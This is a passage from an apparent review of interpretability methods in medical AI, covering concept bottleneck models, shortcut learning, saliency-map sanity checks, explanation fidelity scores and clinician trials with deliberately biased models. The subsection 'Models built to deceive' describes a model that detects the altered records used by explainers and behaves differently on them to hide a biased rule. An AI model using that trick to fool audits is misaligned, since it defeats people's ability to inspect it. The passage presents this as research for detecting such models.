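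A model can have low measured leakage without using its findings to predict the answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on artificial data, with one training run each. A standard bottleneck model had a leakage score of 0.052, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but only because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from the findings.

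Some hidden information may be medically relevant, particularly if the list of findings is incomplete. In such cases, Koh and colleagues suggest adding a direct connection from the image to the diagnosis. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts these connections as another route for leakage. A radiologist could delete a bone spur from the findings, and the model could still use it through the direct connection.

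### The layers that detect a finding

Even without leakage, a doctor can't follow how the network arrived at "fluid around the lung: 0.91". It may have used a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Lingshu, a medical model that handles images and text, for a shortcut. Its internal numbers identified collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.786. Many of the patients already had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. When the test included only collapsed lungs without a drain, the AUC fell to 0.598. That test had only 92 images, and on a second dataset the AUC was 0.851, so the model probably detects more than the tube. Lingshu isn't a concept bottleneck model, but the network that predicts findings in such a model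 could learn the same shortcut.

Training models to detect named findings may make shortcuts less harmful. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species one type of background in training and a different one in the test. The black box was wrong 63% of the time and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. Many species share a wing colour, so the network learns to recognize that colour against several backgrounds. The bottleneck models' error rate was still far above the 20% on ordinary photographs. The detectors need as much testing as a black box does, but a hospital can test them one finding at a time against radiologists' labels.

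### Models built on large pretrained networks

Some developers now start from a large pretrained network, leave it unchanged, and train only a readable model on top. Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, used DINOv3, which was trained on everyday images, not medical ones. Their model finds 144 visual patterns without labelled findings and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. To score each diagnosis, it multiplies each strength by a weight and adds the results, much as an additive model does.

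A doctor can't weigh 144 patterns, so the program sorts them into a smaller number of scales, each contrasting two groups of diagnoses. Regrouping the terms of a sum doesn't change the total, so the shorter explanation still accounts for the whole score. The names of the scales come later, mostly from medical image-and-text models that match clinical terms to the images at each end. These names are a post-hoc interpretation and could be wrong.

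Huang and colleagues report that their model matches the best published results on skin lesions and blood cells and exceeds them on bone-marrow cells. On chest X-rays, its AUC is 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points lower than that of models that had been trained on X-rays or used sharper images. These gaps are approximate because the published models were tested with different procedures.

The team also planted a shortcut in the training data. The shortcut ended up on a single scale, and removing that scale raised accuracy by about 20 points on images where the shortcut was misleading. This partly answers the objection about opaque layers, since a developer can remove a shortcut without understanding how the network detects it. However, the program flags suspicious scales by comparing them with recorded details such as the direction of the X-ray, so it is less likely to flag a shortcut that nobody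 recorded.

*CADENCE* (2026) applies a related idea to a pretrained network for electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It breaks the network's internal numbers into simpler patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. These patterns detected atrial fibrillation better than the original numbers at the network's sixth layer (AUC 0.954 compared with 0.910), but worse at the first (0.677 compared with 0.724). The comparison used each pattern's peak over the recording but the average of the original numbers, which may explain some of the differences.

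### Wearable heart monitors

Smartwatches measure the pulse with light shone through the skin, and movement often spoils the signal. *Reduction of motion artifacts from photoplethysmography signals using learned convolutional sparse coding* (2025) describes a method that cleans the signal by rebuilding it from recurring pulse shapes, and reports a 23% reduction in average error on recordings of daily activities. Guo (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Medical Applications*, presents a system that marks the spoiled stretches so other software can ignore them. Guo also includes SiamAF, a model that learns what ECG and pulse signals have in common. *SiamAF* (2023) reports that the model detects atrial fibrillation better than earlier networks on three external test sets. Guo calls SiamAF interpretable because what it learns reflects physiology, which is a looser use of the word than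 calling a model interpretable because a doctor can check its calculations.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse learned kernels for interpretable and efficient medical time series processing*, describe a model, SMoLK, that is simple enough to inspect directly. It learns a set of short waveforms, slides each one along the signal, and records how well it matches at every point. For heart rhythms, the score is

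z = b + Σ wₘ × mean(max(0, x ∗ kₘ + bₘ)),

where x is the signal, kₘ is a waveform, x ∗ kₘ is the match at each point, wₘ is the waveform's weight, and b and bₘ are constants. The smallest version has 12 waveforms, which fit on one page. The largest has 384, so few doctors would look at them all.

The largest version of SMoLK scored 0.869 at finding spoiled stretches of pulse signal, measured by overlap with human markings, where 1 is perfect. The best black box scored 0.878. On recordings of people running, SMoLK was slightly ahead, at 0.832 against 0.825. Using Grad-CAM or SHAP to locate the spoiled stretches from another black box's predictions scored much lower, at about 0.7. The three datasets came from only 15, 15 and 12 people.

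For heart rhythms, Chen and colleagues can trace each waveform's contribution back to the part of the ECG that produced it. In a test on a condition that lengthens one interval of the heartbeat, the trace highlighted that interval. But the model also adds terms for the frequencies in the signal, which the trace leaves out. A doctor who saw only the highlighted ECG would miss part of the calculation, even though the model is interpretable.

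The team trained the rhythm model on one collection of ECGs and tested it on recordings from other hospitals. These are the AUCs on the new recordings:

| Rhythm | SMoLK (largest version) | Black-box network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.953 | 0.926 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.802 | 0.761 |
| Other rhythms | 0.551 | 0.710 |

SMoLK was better at recognizing atrial fibrillation but did little better than guessing on other abnormal rhythms, which made up more than half of the test recordings. In cross-validation on the original collection, the two models had scored almost the same on those rhythms, 0.809 and 0.799. A developer who had tested only on that collection would have concluded that the interpretable model performed no worse.

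## Do post-hoc explanations show what the model really does?

Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong about the black box for some patients. If it matched the black box for every patient, the hospital could make its predictions with the explanation, which is interpretable, and would not need the black box.

A surrogate model can give reasons for a prediction the black box did not make, and it matters to a doctor which patients this affects. Suppose a black box predicts whether each of 1,000 pneumonia patients will survive, and it is right about 950 of them. A surrogate agrees with it on 950 patients, so its fidelity is 95%. In the worst case, the 50 patients they disagree on are the 50 the black box got wrong. Since there are only two possible answers, the surrogate is right about all 50, and it gives reasons for the opposite of what the black box predicted.

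Suppose the black box has learned that asthma lowers risk, and those 50 patients are asthmatics who died after it predicted that they would live. A surrogate that uses only age and blood pressure could reach 95% fidelity without including the asthma rule. The surrogate would then be a better model than the one used on patients, and a developer who relied on it would approve the black box without seeing that rule.

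If the disagreements fell at random, only two or three of them would be among the errors, and the fidelity would still be 95%. Once developers know the outcomes, they can tell these situations apart by measuring fidelity separately for the patients the black box got wrong. Hospital software could also display the surrogate's prediction beside the black box's, so that a doctor sees when they differ. In the worst case above, the black box would be wrong every time they differed.

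Rudin's argument is weaker against explanations that aren't meant to stand in for the whole model. In the earlier example with fever and confusion, "without the confusion, her predicted risk would be 10%" is exactly true of model A, although it leaves out how the model predicts risk for other patients. Rudin partly allows for this. She thinks many of these methods usefully summarize a model's predictions, but she wants developers to call the results "summaries" or "trends" instead of explanations.

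### Same predictions, different reasons

Even a surrogate that agrees with the black box on nearly everyone may use different information. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and that age and criminal history are both correlated with race. The race term in ProPublica's model could therefore have absorbed errors from fitting straight lines to curved effects, and COMPAS may not use race at all.

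Medical features are correlated in the same way, so a surrogate fitted to real patients can attribute a prediction to the wrong one. Han and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of kidney estimates by drawing each invented patient's features at random, so race was unrelated to age or creatinine and could not act as a proxy for either. Their surrogate was far from complete. The language models' estimates tended to cluster around particular values, which the surrogate's formula smoothed out. It still revealed the race adjustment because the researchers had one specific question and controlled the inputs.

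### Scoring explanations of patient records

SHAP's shares always add up correctly, but Selbæk and Hammer point out that a made-up list with the same total would too, so this doesn't prove fidelity to the model. In the SHAP chart for "Patient 22", someone could move 10 points from chest pain to cholesterol without changing the total.

Selbæk and Hammer therefore set a harder test. They turn a method's explanations into one curve per feature, look up a new patient's features on the curves, add up the results, and compare the total with the black box's prediction. Their score, R², is 1 if the curves reproduce the predictions perfectly and 0 if they do no better than always guessing the average prediction. As a check, they shuffle the values along each curve, which should make a good explanation score much worse.

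| Method | R² | R² after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 |

*Partial dependence* sets one feature to the same value for every patient and averages the black box's predictions. *Accumulated local effects* changes a feature in small steps and adds up the changes in prediction, calculating each one from patients whose real values are close to that step.

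Even SHAP's curves missed about a fifth of the variation in the black boxes' predictions, partly because separate curves can't show interactions between features. LIME scored low because its settings shrank the effects, and rescaling its curves raised the score to 0.76. SHAP's lead also depends on the data. On artificial datasets with unrelated features, it did slightly worse than partial dependence. Only three of the 13 real datasets are medical. The test also averages over many patients, so it doesn't check the list that a doctor sees for one patient.

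Selbæk and Hammer also deliberately damaged explanations to test some of the measures researchers use to grade them. One measure, infidelity, did not give shuffled explanations worse scores. Two others, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, rated the damaged versions above the intact ones. A published score for an explanation method may therefore mean little unless the measure has passed a check like this.

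Fan and colleagues (2026) tested six explanation methods on hospital records, using networks that follow a patient's diagnoses and laboratory results over time. They trained three networks on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They then deleted the features that a method had marked as important, and separately those it had marked as unimportant, and measured how far the predicted probability fell each time. If deleting the important features lowers the probability by 0.4 and deleting the others lowers it by 0.1, the method scores 0.4 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.36.

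For comparison, they also marked features at random. LIME and DeepLIFT, a method that traces changes through the network layer by layer, each did worse than random marking in three of the nine combinations of network and task. SHAP beat random marking in all nine, as did *integrated gradients*, which adds up gradients as the input changes step by step from a baseline to the patient's real record. Integrated gradients also beat SHAP in seven.

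A method that combines a network's attention weights with gradients performed best, beating random marking in all six combinations where it could be used. This suggests that attention can help explain a network if developers don't rely on the raw weights alone. LIME may have scored lower because Fan's team gave it only 200 variants per patient. All the scores also depend on a network's output for records with parts deleted, which may look unlike anything in its training data.

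### When explanations conflict

The SHAP and LIME charts for Patient 22 gave different main reasons for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of conflict in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They measured whether explanation methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. The methods often disagreed, and the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between them.

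LIME and SHAP can both be right when they disagree, because they answer different questions. LIME describes the effect of small changes around one patient, while SHAP compares her with a background group. Agreement between them is also weak evidence that they show what the model does. In the fever and confusion example, SHAP and equally weighted LIME agreed, but neither distinguished model A from model B.

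In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care about conflicts between explanation methods. They showed the clinicians a tool that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates, along with the three main factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, one method's top factor matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. For another patient, both methods included the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

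The clinicians were not very worried, as long as the warning was accurate. One senior doctor said he could think of many cases in which different evidence led to the same conclusion. Most said they would use a warning as a prompt to examine the patient, and for that purpose the listed factors may not matter much.

This is weak reassurance, because every warning the clinicians saw was correct. In the interviews, they also only said what they would do and made no real decisions. Rahman's team treated a factor as correct if it matched the vital sign that triggered the alarm, but the model may have predicted the alarm from something else, so the explanation that looked wrong could have been the faithful one. Clinicians had no way to tell. One doctor judged by plausibility, preferring an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth".

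### Models built to deceive

LIME and SHAP explain a black-box model by testing it on altered records, many of which describe people who could not exist. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built a model with a detector that distinguishes real records from altered ones. The model applied a biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to the altered records, so the explanations mostly described the harmless rule.

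Their examples came from criminal justice and lending, but a hospital model could similarly base its predictions on a patient's insurance while the explanation listed blood pressure. A hospital that suspected this could compare the model's predictions for real patients who differ in their insurance but are otherwise similar.

A model that was not designed to mislead can cause a milder form of the problem. On artificial data with closely related features, Selbæk and Hammer found that partial dependence reproduced tree-based models well, with an R² of about 0.9, but reproduced a neural network poorly, with an R² of 0.54. They suspect that the neural network makes exaggerated predictions for combinations of values that almost never occur, though they did not test this. If they are right, an explanation that relies on such combinations would describe the network's predictions for patients who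 are very unlikely to exist.

### Sanity checks for heat maps

Judging a heat map by eye is unreliable, because a map can outline the organs in an X-ray without depending on anything the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. If the map still looks the same once all the weights are random, it can't have been showing what the network learned.

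They also trained networks on shuffled labels. A network can memorize which random label belongs to which training image, but it can't learn any real connection between the two. If a map of a CT scan looked the same when the network had been trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map would not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed. Randomizing the weights barely changed its maps, which resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that marks outlines in any picture. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several layers had become random, the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the original, but a bird's outline was still visible. Someone who looked only at the outline could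 mistake the map for a real explanation.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated Adebayo's weight test on chest X-rays with eight saliency methods. Five failed on images of collapsed lungs and two on images of pneumonia. Guided Backprop passed on both, although it had failed in Adebayo's study.

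The pass mark may explain the difference. Arun's team passed a method if randomizing the weights changed its maps at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray. Chest X-rays have similar layouts, so two patients' maps may already look alike, which would make the test easier to pass. Another of their results supports Adebayo's doubts. On pneumonia, Guided Backprop's maps matched the marked areas no better with the trained network than with a random one.

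Developers still use the weight randomization test on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed considerably when the weights were randomized. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the network and still highlight the wrong place.

### Heat maps against radiologists' marks

Researchers can also check whether a map highlights the area where experts marked the disease. Arun and colleagues scored this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect map. *Precision* is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and *recall* is the share of the marked area that the map highlights.

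| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the experts' marks | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average of the experts' marks is the same for every patient, whatever their X-ray shows. Yet it located pneumonia better than the heat maps from seven of the eight methods. XRAI, which highlights whole regions instead of single pixels, did better than the average on both datasets, but it failed the weight test on both. A method can therefore find the disease fairly well without depending much on what the network has learned.

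Arun's team also trained the same type of network twice and compared the two networks' heat maps. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, XRAI's maps of collapsed lungs scored 0.64 and those of another method, SmoothGrad, scored 0.18. Low similarity doesn't prove that the maps are wrong, since two networks can make similar predictions from different parts of an image. But if a hospital retrains its network, the heat maps might highlight different areas even though the network's accuracy stays the same.

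Two years later, Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). All seven were worse than the radiologists at locating ten common findings, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. For Grad-CAM, the gap was largest when the finding was small or complex in shape. Its maps were also more accurate when the network was more confident, so a doctor is likely to get the least accurate maps in uncertain cases, when she most wants help.

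Three-dimensional scans are even harder to explain. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps without knowing which model had produced them. He judged that 37 highlighted a slice containing the lesion and that none accurately located its core.

Heat maps do much better when people rate how sensible they look. Clinicians gave *PulmoX-Net*'s maps for 100 chest X-rays an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. The network had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so the ratings don't cover the maps it produces when it is wrong.

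Rudin objects to demonstrations of this kind. She shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the maps are almost identical. Someone who saw only the husky map would think it explained the network's answer. A developer could run the same check on an X-ray by comparing the maps for pneumonia and for a collapsed lung.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

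Suppose a heat map for a pneumonia prediction highlights a metal marker near the patient's shoulder. The map may be faithful, in which case the network relies on the marker and the developer needs a better network. But the network may have used the lung instead, and then the map is unfaithful and the developer needs a better explanation method.

Comparisons with radiologists' marks can't separate these failures. A perfectly faithful map of a network that looks for shoulder markers would score close to zero, while the average picture in Arun's study scored 0.465 without describing any network. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* had this problem with images of glaucoma, an eye disease. The maps mostly highlighted the areas that doctors examine when the researchers used their own images, but on images from elsewhere the match disappeared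 and the networks were less accurate. The researchers suspect that the networks had stopped using the right areas, but they acknowledge that flaws in the mapping methods could produce the same result.

A more direct test is to remove part of the image and see how well the network still predicts. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays, training some networks on whole images and others on images with the lungs blacked out. Even with a rectangle around the lungs removed, networks trained on such images reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.72 and 0.60, so those three facts don't fully account for the networks' results.

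Some of the remaining information could be medical, because signs of disease can extend beyond the lungs. But a radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of 35 conditions. When the networks trained with the rectangle removed were tested on X-rays from another source, their AUCs fell to between 0.52 and 0.58, close to guessing. Most of what they had learned was apparently specific to the original collection.

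Networks trained on whole images also did better when Sourget's team removed the lungs from the images than when they removed everything except the lungs. A heat map that highlighted areas outside the lungs in such a network might well be faithful. A map that highlighted only the lungs would look better to a radiologist but leave out much of what the network used.

### Shortcuts that developers find and miss

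The best evidence for post-hoc explanations comes from developers using them to find shortcuts that models have learned. During the pandemic, many teams trained networks to recognize COVID-19 on chest X-rays, often using images of infected and healthy patients from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used heat maps and artificially altered images to find out what these networks had learned. The networks relied partly on text markers and the edges of the images, and they performed worse on X-rays from new hospitals. The heat maps did not need to be precise in this case, because anyone could see that a letter in the corner had nothing to do with the disease.

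Sourget and colleagues had a similar success with SHAP, which showed that pacemakers raised their network's score for an enlarged heart. Many patients with an enlarged heart have a pacemaker, but the device doesn't enlarge the heart, so a doctor can recognize the shortcut immediately. The SHAP map also highlighted the heart itself, which means the network was using both relevant and irrelevant information.

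Other highlighted areas lay near the edge of the image and contained nothing the researchers could identify. SHAP may also fail to show a shortcut that has no location, such as a noise pattern that one scanner adds to every image, so a developer could read thousands of maps without noticing it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this limit in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in training images, so they knew which networks relied on them. The explanation methods were poor at revealing a shortcut when the user did not know what to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Heat maps also sometimes seemed to show a shortcut in networks that had none.

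These results are compatible with the COVID-19 work. A developer who already suspects text markers can check whether the maps highlight them, then cover the markers to confirm that the network relies on them. Maps that highlight nothing suspicious are much weaker evidence that the network has no shortcuts.

Sourget's team also studied networks that detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye. SHAP highlighted the optic disc, where doctors look for the disease. Doctors compare the pale cup in the centre of the disc with the whole disc, because disc size alone doesn't indicate glaucoma. For networks that were shown only the disc, the team slightly enlarged the visible area in patients with glaucoma. The AUC rose to 1.0, so these networks responded strongly to size. A heat map of the disc could therefore be faithful and reassuring even if the network relied on the disc's size instead of the comparison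 doctors make.

### Do written reasons match the answers?

A language model's written reason can be medically true and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Doctors know that a high waist-hip ratio raises the risk of heart disease. Han and colleagues also fitted surrogates to the three language models' estimates of ten-year cardiovascular risk. The waist-hip ratio had about nine times as large an effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates as on GPT-4's, and no clear effect on Gemini 1.5 Pro's. If Gemini had written that a patient's waist-hip ratio increased her risk, most doctors would have agreed, even though the ratio made no measurable difference to its estimates on average.

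Uric acid is a clearer case. High levels are associated with a higher risk of cardiovascular disease, but Gemini's risk estimates fell slightly as uric acid rose. A written explanation that followed the textbook would have misstated the direction of uric acid's effect on those estimates.

Han's team asked for estimates without reasons, so their results don't show how often the written reasons would have been false. They cite earlier work by Omiye and colleagues, who asked language models how to estimate kidney function. Several models recommended the old formula, which adjusts for race. These answers are a useful warning, but they don't show what a model does with a patient's data. Gemini 1.5 Pro's kidney estimates hardly differed by race, so a description of the old formula would not have matched them.

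Entering the same patient twice with one detail changed, such as race, can reveal an influence that the written reasons leave out. But developers have to think of the detail first, and they face the same difficulty with unknown shortcuts in X-rays.

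## Do explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors?

Fidelity tests measure how well an explanation matches the model, but they don't measure how doctors will use it. A doctor may ignore a faithful explanation, or may find an unfaithful one odd enough to re-examine the patient and discover that the model was wrong. To learn whether explanations help clinicians catch such errors, researchers have to give clinicians cases to decide, show explanations to only some of the clinicians, and compare the two groups' mistakes.

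### Counting the errors that doctors catch

An experiment that tests whether explanations help doctors catch a model's errors needs a *prediction-only arm*, a comparison group that sees the model's prediction without an explanation. Without this group, researchers can only compare doctors who see both the prediction and the explanation with doctors who have no model, and any improvement may come entirely from the prediction.

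Researchers also have to separate the cases the model got right from the cases it got wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, and gets 80 right. Suppose also that doctors who see no explanations accept 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. They then accept 64 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer means choosing the right one, so the doctors make 68 correct decisions.

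Now suppose that explanations lead the doctors to accept 90% of all answers. They accept 72 right answers and reject only 2 wrong ones, for a total of 74 correct decisions. Their accuracy has risen by six points, but they catch half as many errors as before. With a different explanation, they might still accept 80% of the right answers but reject half of the wrong ones. They would again make 74 correct decisions but catch 10 errors.

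| | No explanation | Explanation that persuades | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 68 | 74 | 74 |

A trial that reported only accuracy would rate the two explanations as equally good. In general,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w),

where p is the share of answers the model gets right, a is the share of right answers that doctors accept, and w is the share of wrong answers that they accept. If explanations raise a and w by the same amount d, accuracy changes by d × (2p − 1). That change is positive whenever the model is right more than half the time, so an explanation that only persuades will still improve the average if the model is good. Doctors catch more errors only if the explanation lowers w.

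Doctors who accepted every answer from the model would be right 80 times in 100, more often than any group in the table. Hospitals still want doctors to check the answers, because some of the 20 wrong ones could be as dangerous as sending home an asthmatic with pneumonia.

### Wrong advice without explanations

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even when it comes without an explanation. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, although no such system existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,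 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers gave the rating "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave it in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. The marks showed the inexperienced readers exactly where to check, but they still often rated the harmless spot as suspicious.

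A model can also mislead clinicians by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. When software that only marks suspicious areas misses a cancer, it produces no mark to explain.

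Clinicians' difficulty in catching a model's errors may have more to do with advice in general than with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice but told some it came from an AI system and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount in both groups.

Doctors might learn from their patients' outcomes which advice to distrust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug's effect was the same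 in both groups.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50. On average, they gave 51 for the other patients but 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group, so the label led them to overrate the drug.

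In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect and the correct rating was 0. The physicians gave average ratings of 67.6 and 47.2. Following the label, they had treated 78% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left each physician with only about seven untreated patients in that group for comparison, and so with little evidence that the label was wrong.

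Vinas and colleagues concede that it can be sensible to follow an official classification when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. In a real hospital, the physicians would have had a medical history and their own experience to check the classification against. But they would rarely see 60 results in a row, each immediately after their decision, so they could also find it harder to learn from feedback.

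### A trial with a deliberately biased model

Unlike these experiments, the randomized trial in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) varied whether clinicians saw an explanation. It included a model with built-in errors. Regulators had recently suggested that explanations would help clinicians cope with a model's mistakes, but nobody had established whether they did.

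The trial included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read short written cases (vignettes) about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) were each to have caused the failure, and a patient could have more than one. The researchers scored accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments, according to the medical news site MDedge.

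Each clinician received nine vignettes, eight of which matter for this comparison. Two came without AI and gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. The other six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. Chance decided whether a clinician saw these predictions alone (231 people) or together with image-based explanations (226 people). These are the changes from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

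| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered 2.3 points, about a fifth of the loss, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made accuracy slightly worse or recovered well over half of the loss. Even at the upper end, clinicians would be about four points less accurate than without AI, so these explanations are unlikely to have made the biased model harmless.

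The trial doesn't suggest that the explanations made clinicians more gullible either. If the explanations had only persuaded clinicians, as in the worked example, accuracy should have risen with the standard model and fallen further with the biased one. Jabbour and colleagues instead estimated that explanations improved accuracy slightly with both models, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

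The result applies to explanations drawn on an image, which can't show a bias that isn't tied to any part of the image, such as overestimating one disease in older patients. An interpretable model or a feature list might expose such a bias, but this trial tested neither.

### Heat maps for surgeons and radiologists

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), describes several other experiments that included a prediction-only comparison. In one of them, by Jin and colleagues, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% at first, without AI, then 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and finally 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heat map.

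The prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of the six points gained with the explained AI, which the study could not have shown without the middle stage. The remaining 0.8 is not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from the extra look at each scan, since the heat map came last. The surgeons changed some decisions because of the heat map, but 31% of those changes were wrong.

In a larger experiment on mammograms, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists. The radiologists relied on wrong suggestions as much with heat maps as without them, and adding numerical information to the heat maps didn't help. Because the experiment tested responses to wrong advice directly, its result is more relevant here than the size of any average gain. The researchers drew the explanations by hand, so the result shows how radiologists respond to heat maps, whichever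 method produced them.

A smaller study by Natali and colleagues also found no benefit from explanations. They gave 16 orthopaedists AI predictions with and without coloured saliency maps, and the maps did not improve their diagnoses. With so few readers, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

### Where intensive-care doctors look

If doctors use explanations to judge advice, they will probably look at them more closely when the advice seems wrong. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this with 19 intensive-care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse.

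Each physician assessed a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed doses that an AI system supposedly recommended, and the physician could keep or change the prescription. Some recommendations were safe and others unsafe. Four explanations appeared next to them: similar cases from the training data, the estimated advantage of the recommended dose, the risk of death, and the most important features.

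Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the physicians looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of that difference to the recommendation itself. The physicians looked at each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 19 people.

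This experiment does not establish that physicians pay no more attention to explanations when advice is unsafe, although Ud Din and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim. Physicians looked at the explanations about a quarter more often when the advice was unsafe, but Nagendran and colleagues say their sample was too small to detect a difference in this measure. There is stronger evidence that the physicians noticed something was wrong, since they looked at the unsafe recommendation for longer.

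The physicians clearly did not adopt the unsafe doses of the blood-pressure drug. Their final doses differed on average by 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute from the unsafe recommendation and by only 0.04 from the safe one. For fluid, the differences were similar, at 155 millilitres per hour from the unsafe recommendation and 171 from the safe one. The physicians may have followed the unsafe advice more readily for fluid than for the drug, or the unsafe fluid advice may have been less extreme.

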